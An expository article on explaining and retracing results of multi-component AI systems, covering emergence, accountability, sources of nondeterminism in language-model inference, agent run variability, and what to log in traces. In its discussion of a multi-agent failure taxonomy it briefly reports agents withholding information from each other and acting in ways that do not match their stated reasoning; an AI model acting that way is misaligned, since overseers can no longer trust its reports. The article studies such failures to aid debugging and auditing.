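# Explaining and retracing the results of intelligent systems whose behaviour emerges from interacting components

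## What it means to explain and to retrace a result

Explaining a result means accounting for it in terms that the person asking understands, and retracing it means using a record to follow the steps and inputs that led to it. Both are usually possible with ordinary software. For example, a payroll program calculates a salary using rules that people wrote, in an order they chose, and an accountant can check the calculation by hand. Both tasks get harder when an intelligent system consists of many components, which are parts such as models, databases or tools that each take inputs and produce outputs. The components pass data to each other, some of them select outputs at random or by rules learned in training, and nobody sets the path to the result in advance.

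Guckert, Gumpfer and colleagues (2021) worked on a delivery planner and on software that helps cardiologists read heart recordings. In *A Conceptual Framework for Establishing Trust in Real World Intelligent Systems*, they report that users trusted both systems less because the results were not sufficiently explained and nobody could fully retrace the procedure. They attribute this to control flow, which is the order in which a system carries out its steps and how it chooses the next one. When control flow depends on random elements, or on the structure and relevance of the input data, reading the program is not enough to find out which steps it took in a particular run.

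The problem has since spread to agents, which are programs that choose and carry out actions towards a goal. Developers now usually build them on a language model. In *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) reviewed the available explanation methods and found that most suit single, static models. These methods work poorly when several agents plan and act together, because an observer mostly cannot see how the agents split up a goal, set priorities and reach decisions.

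### Two ways to plan a route

Guckert and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the travelling salesman problem, in which a vehicle must visit every city once and return to its starting point by a short route. Under the nearest-neighbour method, the vehicle always goes next to the closest unvisited city. Anyone can check such a route step by step, since city B follows city A because no other unvisited city was closer to A. The method involves no chance, so repeating it gives the same route.

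The routes are often poor, though. For example, suppose a depot is at kilometre 0 of a straight road, with customers 1 km and 4 km to the east and another 1.5 km to the west. The nearest-neighbour method goes 1 km east, then 2.5 km back to the western customer, because the far eastern one is 3 km away. It then goes 5.5 km east to the last customer and 4 km home. Each step has a good reason, but the route totals 13 km, and going west first would have taken only 11 km.

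Evolutionary search works on whole routes at once. It keeps a population of candidate routes and makes new ones by mutation (altering a route at random) and recombination (joining randomly chosen pieces of two routes). A replacement rule then determines which candidates stay, commonly by comparing their cost. After many thousands of rounds, the surviving routes can be much better than any that a simple step-by-step rule would find. But if a user asks why customer 12 comes before customer 7, the answer is that a random change put her there and the routes with that change happened to survive. Guckert and colleagues concede that these random variations are hard to justify to an end user, and add that the search succeeds through them.

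### Four demands

Somebody who complains that a result is unexplained may want any of four things:

1. a reason why the result is good;
2. an account of how the system produced it;
3. a retracing of the steps from a record of the run (one execution of the system, from its starting input to its result);
4. a reproduction, that is, the same result again.

People often treat these four demands as one, but a system can meet any one of them while failing the other three. Guckert and colleagues imagine an experienced planner who believes that a van passing a customer's door should always deliver immediately. An evolutionary search gives her a plan in which the van drives past one customer and delivers to that customer later, and the plan is better by the company's own measures.

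The company can tell her why the plan is good without knowing where it came from. It calculates the plan's cost, moves the stop to where she wants it, recalculates the cost and shows her the difference.

It can also describe how the program arrived at the plan: the program kept a pool of candidates, altered and combined them at random, and discarded the more expensive ones. This description requires no record of the run. But it applies equally to every plan the program has returned, including the bad ones, so it gives her no reason to accept this one.

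Retracing a result requires a record of the search. If the program logged every parent, mutation and replacement, someone can go back to when the stop moved, but that may not help her. Hart and Ross drew family trees of this kind for evolutionary searches in 2001. Guckert and colleagues judge that such pictures are hard to follow and of limited value as explanations because they contain so many operations. Guckert and colleagues also logged part of their own planner's search, but could still only surmise which change in the plan caused its last improvement.

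*Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (National Academies, 2019) defines reproduction as getting consistent results from the same input data, steps, methods, code and conditions of analysis. A sealed program that always starts its random choices from the same stored number, the seed, will return the same plan each time, but repeating the run teaches the planner nothing new about the plan. (With the source code, she could switch on logging and run it again, so reproduction is often an easy way to get a record after the fact.) The opposite case, a run that can be retraced but not reproduced, matters more in practice. If the program took its travel times from a live traffic service, nobody can recreate that morning's traffic, but anyone can still retrace the run if the log kept the figures. The National Academies ask researchers to publish intermediate results and outputs when a step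 is nondeterministic, meaning it may give a different output on the same input, and cannot be reproduced even in principle.

The terms are used inconsistently. Guckert and colleagues associate "interpretability" with the question "Why?" and "explainability" with the question "How?". *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science research on explanation, uses the two words as synonyms and reserves "justification" for a reason why a decision is good, which need not describe how anyone reached it. It is safer to ask which of the four things somebody wants than to rely on the word they use.

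### Emergent behaviour

Guckert and colleagues called the awkward parts of their systems "emergent". A whole system's behaviour is emergent when it arises from the interaction of the system's parts and is not a property of any part alone. The usual example is a traffic jam, which arises from the interaction of many cars. Iivari (2016), in *Endogenously Emergent Information Systems*, doubts that any definition would satisfy everybody and instead uses a list of typical features: complexity, interaction with the environment, learning, lack of central control and unpredictability.

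In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) considers a system of parts and a rule that turns their state at one moment into their state at the next. He calls a property of the whole weakly emergent if it follows from the rule and the external conditions, chiefly the starting state, but can be derived only by simulation, which means working out the state at each moment in turn.

His main example is Conway's Game of Life, played on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive a moment before, and a live cell survives if two or three were. Start with the R pentomino, a connected group of five live cells, and ask whether it will grow for ever. As far as anyone knew when Bedau wrote, the only way to find out was to run it. It throws off debris and small travelling patterns, and after 1,103 steps it settles down. (The very end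 of the argument is not simulation, since one has to see that the leftover pieces can only stay still or repeat themselves.)

Weak emergence allows retracing because every aspect of a weakly emergent result can be derived, even when chance plays a part. Bedau counts each random event as another external condition, so anyone who has the list of random draws can derive the result as surely as in a system without chance.

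The derivation is less useful for explanation, because it is about as long as the run itself and full of accidental detail. Bedau admits that it may be too unstructured for anyone to survey. So a trace, the ordered record of a run's inputs, outputs, messages and changes of state, can be complete and correct without helping its reader understand the result.

A step-by-step trace may also hide a simpler explanation at the level of the whole. For most random Life fields, one has to run the field to find out whether a "glider", a five-cell pattern that travels across the grid, will soon appear. But running many fields shows quite accurately how often this happens. *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* reports related experiments on one-dimensional grids of the same general kind, in which processes that allow no shortcut in full detail can become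 predictable when described more coarsely. So even if a particular outcome can only be found by simulation, the pattern it belongs to may still have a short explanation.

In the undated slides *On Emergent Misbehavior*, Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, suspects that emergence is "more glitter than substance". On this view, weak emergence is a name for whatever current theories fail to explain. Traffic jams, for example, look emergent until somebody adds to the model the rule that in heavy traffic a faster car cannot overtake and has to brake. The jams then follow from that rule.

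Bedau answered this in 1997. His definition depends on which derivations exist, not on whether anyone has found them, and even a calculator of unlimited speed would still have to simulate. Huneman (2008), in *Emergence Made Ontological?*, likewise argues that whether one can compress a simulation does not depend on our cognitive abilities. In the Game of Life, a proof supports this view. One can build a universal computer inside the game, so the undecidability of the halting problem rules out any general method for telling whether an arbitrary starting pattern will ever settle.

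That defends the concept, but it gives much less support to the way people use the word about real systems, because they hardly ever show that a shorter derivation is impossible. When an engineer calls an outage emergent, Rushby's reading, that we have not explained it yet, is probably the right default. His slides are less dismissive than the phrase about glitter. His own diagnosis includes the claim that some complex systems have no accurate description simpler than the system itself, and he allows that it may be useful to treat their failures as different in kind. He also shows how such failures can arise from sound parts. Engineers verify that components A and B together guarantee one property, and that A and C together guarantee another. When they connect all three, the first property fails because C disturbs the exchange between A and B, although A and B behave correctly and C does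 everything the engineers verified about it. An investigator who looks for a broken part will not find one, so calling such a failure emergent at least directs the search to the interactions.

### Whether a system can be inscrutable

*The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) raises a different objection, about responsibility. It argues that calling a computer system inscrutable is a category error that is convenient for the system's builders. Treating a system's effects as unforeseeable, Kroll writes, "pre-apologizes" for its failures. Somebody decided that the system was fit for a purpose, and others can demand to see that person's reasons, along with the requirements, the rejected alternatives and the tests. Outsiders can also learn a good deal from inputs and outcomes alone. Kroll's example is an audit of COMPAS, a risk score used in American bail decisions, by the news organisation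 ProPublica. Without explaining any individual score, the audit found that COMPAS wrongly marked black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones.

He also argues that any system can be fully reproducible, even one that requires randomness, and that a builder who leaves out reproducibility where it matters commits malpractice.

Weak emergence does not excuse builders who cannot retrace a result. If a result follows from the rules and the external conditions, a builder who kept neither the conditions nor the random draws chose to lose them. Kroll concedes that mathematics limits what anyone can establish by analysing software, and that not every system is easy to analyse, but he claims that designers can work around those limits.

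The claim about reproduction seems too strong for many present systems, whose operators do not own all the components. A company whose agent calls another firm's model and reads live web pages cannot restore either to an earlier state. It could have recorded what they returned, so it keeps some of the choice Kroll insists on, but only over what to record. Even that choice is not always the operator's. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) surveyed the documentation of 47 platforms for delivering software and serving models, and found none that by default records a content-based fingerprint of everything an agent's behaviour depends on: model version, instructions, tool definitions, retrieval and runtime settings. Of the 27 platforms for models and agents, 16 offer version numbers by default, but these are labels that can stop matching what they name. This supports Kroll's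 view that opacity comes from design decisions, though here the platform's designers made them.

Kroll's remedy also leaves a gap, because evidence that a system is fit for its purpose does not show what happened in a particular run that went wrong. His later paper, *Outlining Traceability* (2021), partly closes this gap by calling for records of how and for what purpose people built the system, and of what the system mechanically did.

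### Who asks, and for what

Kroll advises deciding who needs to learn what before writing an explanation. The delivery planner is a *user* who has to decide whether to act on the plan. Guckert and colleagues think she needs to hear, in her own language, both how the search derived the plan and why it is good. A raw trace is not enough for this. In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) note that agents' traces are often too long and complex for non-technical readers, and that most tools for analysing them serve debugging and monitoring. They built a method that turns a trace into a readable account for users. They state that it does not assess whether the agent's final answer is correct, so a user with a faithful account of the process must still judge the answer.

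*Developers* want to find the step that failed. The standard tool for explaining a single prediction is feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) found that these scores ranked inputs consistently for static predictions (a rank correlation of 0.86) but could not reliably diagnose failures in agents' multi-step runs. Checking traces of the runs against a fixed list of criteria did locate the breakdowns. Agents lost track of the state of their task 2.7 times as often in failed runs as in successful ones, but this correlation does not establish what caused the failures.

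An *auditor* or regulator examines the system afterwards, from outside. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the need to reconstruct which artifacts, configurations and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time, and who was responsible for them. To support this, Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires automatic logging in high-risk systems. The chain often spans several companies, so researchers on "decision provenance" want to expose the flow of data between organisations as well as the model. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), a study of the social network's recommender, observes that this literature specifies what should be traceable but does not map where the chain breaks in a large system in operation. Azarang adds a stricter check, which asks whether the evidence available at the time justified releasing the system. Unlike a record of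 origins, this check can find that the release was unjustified.

The *affected person*, such as someone refused a loan by a bank, may never see the system. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation promises such people "meaningful information about the logic involved". *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) objects that an explanation of an algorithm is only a heuristic for how it arrived at a decision and does not give the reason for taking it. The paper points to European guidelines that ask for more, including why the categories of data are pertinent and why the profile is relevant to the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that developers and authorities should justify the model's use on everybody, which takes statistical expertise to assess, while the applicant is concerned with what she could change or contest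 in her own case. The two positions are compatible if the bank must justify the model to someone competent to check it and must give the applicant the facts of her case. Kroll would emphasise the duty to justify the model, since he thinks an individual right to explanation fails to provide understanding even of single decisions and misses discrimination that shows only across a group.

Most of these demands depend on a record of the run, which largely determines the order of the work. Anyone making a system traceable first finds where its path depends on random draws, timing or outside services rather than on the program text alone, and records those. They can then rerun the case, in full or from a chosen step, and read the trace for the component and step that look responsible. They test that suspicion by changing the step and observing the outcome. To explain patterns that no single component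 produced, they compare many runs. Only after this work can they give users a sound explanation, and they then check separately whether users' trust matches the system's reliability.

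## Finding why a result cannot be retraced

If an operator runs a system twice on what looks like the same input and gets different results, something else must have changed between the runs. It could be a random number, another customer's request on the same server, a web page that somebody edited overnight, or a note the system stored last week. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) observe in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that developers who see an agent fail may be unable to tell whether the cause is a real defect, an accident of sampling, a condition in the environment, or a mixture of these. An easy first step is to repeat the case several times within a few minutes, again on another day, and again after a restart, because different causes affect different repetitions.

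### Random draws

Like the evolutionary planner, a language model generating text takes its random numbers from a long sequence that the seed determines. At each step the model computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token. A setting called temperature controls how often the model draws a token other than the highest-scoring one. At temperature 0 it never does.

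If random draws are the only cause, runs made minutes apart will differ until the operator fixes the seed. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service that fixes the seed and records it in a receipt for each output. Its developers ran 1,000 prompts on two machines with the same type of graphics processor (GPU). Across 10,000 runs, the texts and the underlying scores matched bit for bit.

One seed for a whole system may not be enough to make its results repeatable. When several components draw random numbers from the same sequence, small differences in timing can change which component gets which number. Giving each component or request its own sequence avoids this. Some operators also have no access to the settings that control randomness. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 does not let users set the temperature. The model was therefore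 run three times on the same 43 software requirements. The success rate was close to 96% every time, but the number of valid test cases changed from run to run for ten of the requirements, so a steady average is little evidence that a particular result can be reproduced.

### Branches that no programmer wrote

Ordinary code branches on conditions that a programmer wrote, whereas a learned model's conditions are spread over millions or billions of trained numbers. For example, if an agent searches the web before it runs a test, no line of its code contains the reason.

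Such a branch can still be repeatable, since the same trained parameters applied to the same input give the same choice if nothing random intervenes. To check a suspicious branch, an investigator feeds the exact input that reached the component back into that component alone several times. If the choice never changes, the variation comes from further upstream. If it does change, either the component is unstable or it receives something missing from the log. The scores of the rejected options also help, because a near tie shows where a tiny disturbance can redirect the whole run.

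Training can even determine which agents communicate with each other. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) studies teams of agents whose communication pattern is learned, and notes that the same method can produce different patterns because of its training data and the randomness in training. Two teams trained with the same method may therefore route the same task differently.

### Software that reassembles itself

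In *Losing Control*, Porter and Rodrigues Filho (2016) built a web server that replaces its own components while serving visitors. It has two ways of handling simultaneous clients, six kinds of cache (a store of recently used files) or none, and two compression methods or none, which makes 2 × 7 × 3 = 42 configurations. The server tries each on live traffic for ten seconds, seven minutes in all, and keeps the one with the best response times. If the traffic changes or responses slow down for about 30 seconds, it either switches to a configuration that worked before on similar traffic or starts experimenting again.

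Someone investigating a slow response from last Tuesday therefore cannot assume that the program running now is the one that produced it. Porter and Rodrigues Filho accept that "we lose the ability to understand exactly how a given system works", but their design limits this loss because the software gives every configuration a unique string that lists its components and their connections. If the log records that string beside each request, an investigator can rebuild Tuesday's server, switch off the reassembly and send the requests again. Any variation that then disappears came from the reassembly.

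To show why the server chose that configuration, the log must also include the measurements behind the choice. Each candidate was tested on a different ten seconds of traffic, and Porter and Rodrigues Filho point out that a faster configuration gets through more requests, which changes the apparent traffic on which the server evaluates it.

### Arithmetic that depends on other people's requests

A hosted language model often returns different text for the same prompt, even at temperature 0, because of how computers add numbers.

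The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result. Computers store most fractional and very large numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of significant digits, about 16 in the common 64-bit format. In that format, (10^20 − 10^20) + 1 gives 1, but 10^20 + (−10^20 + 1) gives 0, because −10^20 + 1 has too many digits to store exactly and rounds to −10^20. Language models mostly use less precise formats, and they add long lists of numbers for every token.

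In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and his colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab (2025) argue that the order in which numbers are added changes with the batch size, the number of requests that the server processes together. When the batch is large, each core can compute one request's sum from beginning to end. When the batch is small, some cores would stand idle, so the software splits each sum into pieces, gives them to different cores and adds the partial sums afterwards. Grouping the same numbers differently can change the last digits of the result. Many engineers instead blame parallel hardware, on the theory that whichever processor core finishes first gets its number added first. The researchers reject this explanation. They repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical bits each time.

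The batch size depends on how busy the server is. The server would return the same outputs if it received exactly the same set of simultaneous requests, but a user sees only her own request, so the result looks random to her. In Bedau's terms, the other requests are an external condition, and she has no record of them. In some models, those requests affect more than rounding. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) explain in *DiFR* that a "mixture of experts" model sends each token to a few specialised subnetworks with limited capacity, so other users' tokens can affect which subnetworks process hers.

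Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature 0, and let it write 1,000 tokens each time. The 1,000 responses included 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, which concerns Feynman's birthplace, 992 responses continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

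The remedy is to rewrite the kernels, the small programs that carry out the GPU's arithmetic, so that they add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical, but generation was slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 texts of about 100 tokens. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a better kernel for attention, the operation that relates each token to the earlier ones, reduced this to 42. The lab had put little work into optimisation, so the remaining 60% increase in time may shrink with further work.

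Others have since looked for methods with less overhead. *LLM-42* (2026) lets the server generate tokens quickly in the usual way, recomputes them in batches of a fixed shape, and releases only the tokens that pass this check. *CoRun* (2026) pads the computation so that its shape no longer depends on the other requests. When it was tested on three models, 32 prompts gave the same tokens with exactly the same probabilities on each model whether they ran alone or together, though the outputs were at most eight tokens long.

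Even with invariant kernels, the server and hardware can still change a result. *Vosti* (2026) points out that a server's scheduler and cache determine what the kernels receive, for instance how the server splits a long prompt, and an invariant kernel cannot make up for a different input. *EigenAI* compared two generations of GPU and found that the models' scores differed by about one part in ten million, which is enough to decide a near tie.

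An operator can test for this cause by repeating one request while changing the other requests in its batch. *BlockLock* (2026) reports such a test on a model split across two GPUs. When the request ran alone, every pair of runs agreed. Under the baseline method of batching, the share of agreeing pairs fell to 72.4% at a batch size of two, 43.6% at four and 21.8% at eight. A customer of a hosted model cannot choose which requests are batched with hers, so she can only check whether results vary more at busy hours.

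### How repeatable is a language model?

Published estimates of how often a model repeats its output seem to contradict each other. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times on questions from eight multiple-choice tasks, at temperature 0 and with a fixed seed. They counted how often all ten responses had identical text and how often all ten gave the same answer. On college mathematics, with a few solved examples in the prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave the same answer all ten times for only half the questions, and identical text for none of them. On a logic task, it gave the same answer all ten times for 99.6% of the questions but identical text for only 36.8%.

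Accuracy on a task differed by up to 15 percentage points between a model's best and worst run. The paper also reports a gap of about 70 points, but this compares two hypothetical cases, one that credits a question if any of the ten runs got it right and one that credits it only if all ten did. Atil and colleagues could not inspect the hosted servers, but when they ran one of the models, Llama-3-8B, on their own machines without the usual speed optimisations, it was deterministic. This fits the explanation that server load causes the variation.

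Two years later, *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) called language-model inference "nearly deterministic", mainly because Karvonen and colleagues had found that more than 98% of tokens match when a second party recomputes them with the same seed. In that experiment, the verifier takes the provider's finished text and checks at each position which token it would have picked next, given the provider's text up to that point. If the two disagree at token 103, the verifier still uses the provider's token 103 when it predicts token 104. A model writing freely has to continue from its own token, and everything after it can change. The experiment therefore doesn't show that regenerated outputs are over 98% identical, as Zhou takes it to.

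So both findings can be right. *LLM-42* also reports that mismatches in single tokens are rare and that the first one causes most of the divergence between texts. Even if each token independently had a 99.9% chance of matching, a text of 1,000 tokens would be identical only 37% of the time.

Zhou's own measurements agree better with Atil's than with the phrase "nearly deterministic". Nine hosted models answered the same prompts repeatedly at temperature 0. On a character-by-character score where 1 means identical text, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.987, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 0.169, and the average over all nine was 0.538. For whole texts, "nearly deterministic" describes Claude Haiku 4.5 and hardly any of the other models.

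### Small differences in a long run

An agent's text becomes part of its next input, so one changed word can lead to a different tool call and different later steps. Suppose that each branch in a run has a 0.98 probability of coming out the same way again, independently of the others. A run with 40 branches then repeats exactly with probability 0.98^40, or about 45%, and a run with 200 branches with probability 0.98^200, or about 2%. For a 200-branch run to repeat nine times out of ten, each branch would have to repeat with a probability of about 99.95%. Huo and colleagues note that agents that fix reported problems in software projects often take more than 40 steps. The calculation mainly shows that a long run can be unlikely to repeat exactly even when each branch is very likely to. Real branches are neither independent nor equally fragile, and a run with no near ties may repeat much more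 reliably than these figures suggest.

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *AgentReplay*. They gave an agent two programming tasks, 50 times each, at temperature 0. On a task from SymPy, a mathematics library, 31 of the 50 runs got stuck in unproductive loops of tool calls and text, and the longest run produced 7.67 times the average number of tokens. On a task from Astropy, an astronomy library, no run got stuck, but the number of tool calls still varied, with a standard deviation of about 10% of the mean. The tools ran live, so rounding may not account for all of this. The experiment does show that switching off random sampling leaves an agent's control flow far from fixed. (Replaying a recorded run is a different matter, because the replay forces the recorded tokens.)

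Different paths can still lead to equivalent results. In *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026) argue for listing the properties that the next stage of work uses, and counting two results as equivalent if they agree on those, instead of starting with a word-for-word comparison. For example, two repairs to a program may look different but pass the same tests and leave the same interfaces in place. This approach is sensible for an investigator too, provided she writes the list before looking at the runs, because otherwise she may be tempted to dismiss every awkward difference as irrelevant.

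### Changed data and stored memory

When a system gives the same result if rerun within a few minutes but a different one a week later, a change in outside data is a likely cause. If the log includes what an outside service returned, an investigator can simply compare it with what the service returns today. Without that record, the investigator can show that the data could have changed, but usually cannot show that it did.

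A component can also change while its name stays the same. *PromptResponse* (2026) cites Chen and colleagues' finding that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023. Sometimes even the provider does not know about the change. Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks. It kept the model from choosing the most likely tokens, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English prompts.

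Where a model's weights are public, outsiders can test for such changes by comparing tokens. An honest provider and a verifier with the same seed agree on 98% of single tokens, so frequent or large disagreements indicate that the provider is running something else. With this method, Karvonen and colleagues could detect a model with 4-bit weights almost perfectly from 300 tokens of output. Outsiders have no reference copy of a closed model, so they can only send it the same test prompts at intervals and watch for a shift in its responses.

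Stored memory makes a system's behaviour depend on what it did before. Porter and Rodrigues Filho sent the self-assembling web server requests for text files, then for images, then for text files again. The server ran experiments for seven minutes in each of the first two phases. In the third, it recognised the traffic and went straight to the configuration it had stored. The text requests were of the same kind both times, so the difference came from the server's history.

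To test whether a system's memory contributed to a result, an investigator runs the case with the memory empty and again from a saved copy of it. A consistent difference between the two suggests that the memory affected the result. The investigator needs to save the copy before restarting the system, because a restart can erase the memory that caused the result.

### Components tuned to each other's errors

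Even when a system's results repeat exactly and its log is complete, people can be unable to say which part is at fault. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley and colleagues call the underlying problem entanglement and sum it up as "changing anything changes everything". The weight a trained model gives one input depends on its other inputs. Suppose a model uses borrowers' income and postcode to predict whether they will repay, and the income data is poor. Training will then make the model rely heavily on the postcode. If someone later corrects the income data, the weight on the postcode will be wrong, although nobody changed it.

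*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) examines a system that captions photographs in three stages. A visual detector lists words for what it finds in the picture. A language model, which never receives the picture, turns the words into 500 candidate captions. A reranker then picks the caption that fits the picture best. In one case, the final caption mentioned a blender that was not there. The detector had proposed the word with a middling score of 0.57, the language model had used it in an odd sentence, and the reranker had chosen that sentence despite the score. All three components contributed to the error, but the log alone does not show how much each contributed.

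The researchers therefore paid workers to repair one component's output at a time. The workers corrected the word lists, struck out captions that were ungrammatical or made no sense, or chose the best of the top ten captions. The system then continued from the corrected output, and other workers judged the final captions for 1,000 images.

| Repaired output | Images with a satisfactory caption |
|---|---|
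| None | 57.8% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, all corrections | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three components | 86.9% |

Repairing the reranker helped more than repairing the detector, which the system's designers had expected to matter most. Correcting the activities in the word list slightly lowered the quality of the captions. Nushi and colleagues explain that the language model could not always form sensible phrases from the corrected list, and produced some such as "a woman holding an office". In another case, a caption got worse after workers removed a computer that the detector had wrongly reported. The language model rated a teddy bear wearing glasses as unlikely and produced a caption about a person instead.

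The fall from 57.8% to 57.1% is seven images in a thousand, which alone would be weak evidence. The objects-only row gives it some support, because adding the other corrections to the object corrections also made the results slightly worse. The entanglement was mild for the system as a whole, since the three separate gains add up to 27.5 percentage points and repairing everything gained 29.1. It shows mainly in individual cases, which are what someone investigating a single bad result has to explain.

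A repair that leaves the result unchanged or makes it worse is a sign of entanglement, which can be checked by repairing components both separately and together. The full set of repairs cost $1,850. The method requires intermediate outputs that people can read and correct, and data that flows without loops. Teams of language-model agents usually meet the first condition because they exchange text, but they often fail the second because they send work back and forth.

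### Breakdowns between agents

Sound parts can also fail in combination, as in Rushby's example. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the most widely used catalogue of failures in teams of agents, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). MAST sorts failures into 14 modes under three headings: flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the result.

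The taxonomy came from close reading of 150 traces. Expert annotators labelled traces independently and reached a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model matched the experts' labels 94% of the time (a kappa of 0.77) and then took over the labelling. The full collection holds 1,642 traces from seven frameworks for building agent teams.

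MAST lists six failures under misalignment between agents: conversations restart and lose their context, or agents fail to ask when something is unclear, drift from the task, withhold information from each other, ignore input, or act in ways that do not match their stated reasoning. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives a share for most of these modes and 32.3% for the group. It presents the figures as its own, but at least one other figure in the list is identical to Cemri's, so they may be copied from MAST. Withheld information accounts for only 0.8% and ignored input for 1.9%. Drift (7.4%), failure to ask (6.8%) and mismatched actions (about 13%, by subtraction) are far more common, and an agent working alone could do all three. If the figures are right, most of the failures MAST classes as misalignment between agents do not obviously require a second agent.

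The catalogue also reflects the systems it came from. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) observes that the agents in MAST's traces shared a workspace and a central coordinator. When agents belong to different owners and keep their context private, some of MAST's failure modes, such as a restarted conversation, do not arise. There are also failures that MAST does not include, such as when no agent discovers that another has the ability the task needs.

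For someone looking for causes, the greater limitation is that annotators assigned the labels after the runs had ended. High agreement shows that annotators notice the same behaviour in a trace, but not that the run would have succeeded without it. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, the mode "incorrect verification" appeared in 94% of failed runs with the model GPT-OSS-120B, but also in 50% of successful ones. The label identifies a flaw in the trace, but labelling more traces cannot establish whether that flaw caused the failure.

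## Recording a run so that it can be retraced

Much of the evidence about why a run went the way it did disappears soon after the run ends. Web pages change, the server keeps no list of the requests it processed together, and a restart clears the memory. Someone therefore has to decide what to record before anything goes wrong.

### What to record at each step

Suppose a shop handles refund requests with three components. A reader picks the facts out of the customer's email, a lookup component fetches the order from a database, and a writer decides and drafts the reply. The shop refunds faulty goods within 30 days of delivery. On 5 June a customer writes that the kettle from order 5521 arrived on 12 May and leaks. The system turns her down, and this invented trace shows the run:

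| Step | Component | Input | Tool call and result | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reader | Customer's email | None | "Order 5521, kettle, leaks" |
| 2 | Lookup | "Order 5521" | Orders database, query 5521: dispatched 2 May, delivery date blank | "Order 5521 is dated 2 May" |
| 3 | Writer | Refund rule; today's date (5 June); outputs of steps 1 and 2 | None | "We cannot refund this order because more than 30 days have passed" |

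The other columns show that the refusal is wrong, although it looks correct from the output column alone, since 34 days lie between 2 May and 5 June. The email gave a delivery date only 24 days back, but the reader dropped it, and the writer never received one. The database gave 2 May as the date of dispatch, but the lookup component passed it on as the date of the order.

The record of each step needs the name of the component that acted, its complete input and its output. For a language model, the complete input includes its instructions, the earlier messages that the software passed on, and anything the software inserted, such as the current date. For each tool call, the record needs the arguments, whether the call succeeded, and the raw result, because a component's summary of the result can be wrong, as in step 2.

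The record also includes facts about the whole run: which components took part, their instructions and tools, the versions of the code and models, the temperature, each component's random seed, and a copy of any stored memory. A version name can stay the same when the code or model changes, so it is safer to record a fingerprint, a short string that is computed from the content and changes whenever the content does. For state outside the system, the record keeps whatever the system received from it.

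Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected most of this without changing the agents' code. They sent every request to the language model through a small relay program, which stored the request, its settings and the reply. The relay also captured any tool calls visible in these exchanges. A component made of ordinary code, as the shop's lookup might be, never calls a model, so it needs its own logging.

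### What missing fields cost

Chen and colleagues used the relay to build TraceElephant, a collection of failed runs for testing how well a program can find the component and the step responsible for a failure. The runs come from three systems. Captain-Agent assembles a new team of agents for each task, and Magentic-One has an orchestrator that directs a fixed set of specialists. Both worked on questions that require web research and other tools. SWE-Agent, a single agent whose planning and tool-use modules count as components, tried to fix reported software problems. Of 380 runs, 220 failed: 85 from Captain-Agent, 91 from Magentic-One and 44 from SWE-Agent.

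Three people with experience in debugging such systems read the complete traces and named the responsible component and the decisive step, defined here as the earliest step at which failure became inevitable. They then discussed the uncertain cases until all three agreed. Before this discussion, their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, which is read like kappa, was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step. It is unclear how many traces these figures cover, because the paper also reports that the annotators divided the traces evenly among themselves. An alpha of 0.64 means that the experts disagreed about the step fairly often, even with the complete traces.

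The main test used a program built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The program could list all the outputs of a run, open the input and output of any step, and submit an answer. It also received the correct answer to the task or, for software repairs, the test results. Chen and colleagues then removed fields from the traces. "Metadata" here covers the task, the agents' instructions and tools, and the system's design documents and code.

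| Trace available to the program | Correct component | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 66% | 30% |
| Without metadata | 57% | 23% |
| Without inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Without either | 54% | 17% |

Removing both kinds of field lowered accuracy on the step by 13 percentage points, or about 29 of the 220 runs. The paper's headline improvement of up to 76% is this same gap as a proportion of the 17%. The last two rows differ by only about four runs, which is too few to interpret. A simpler method that put the whole trace into a single prompt also fell, from 28% to 16%, so the loss is not specific to one program.

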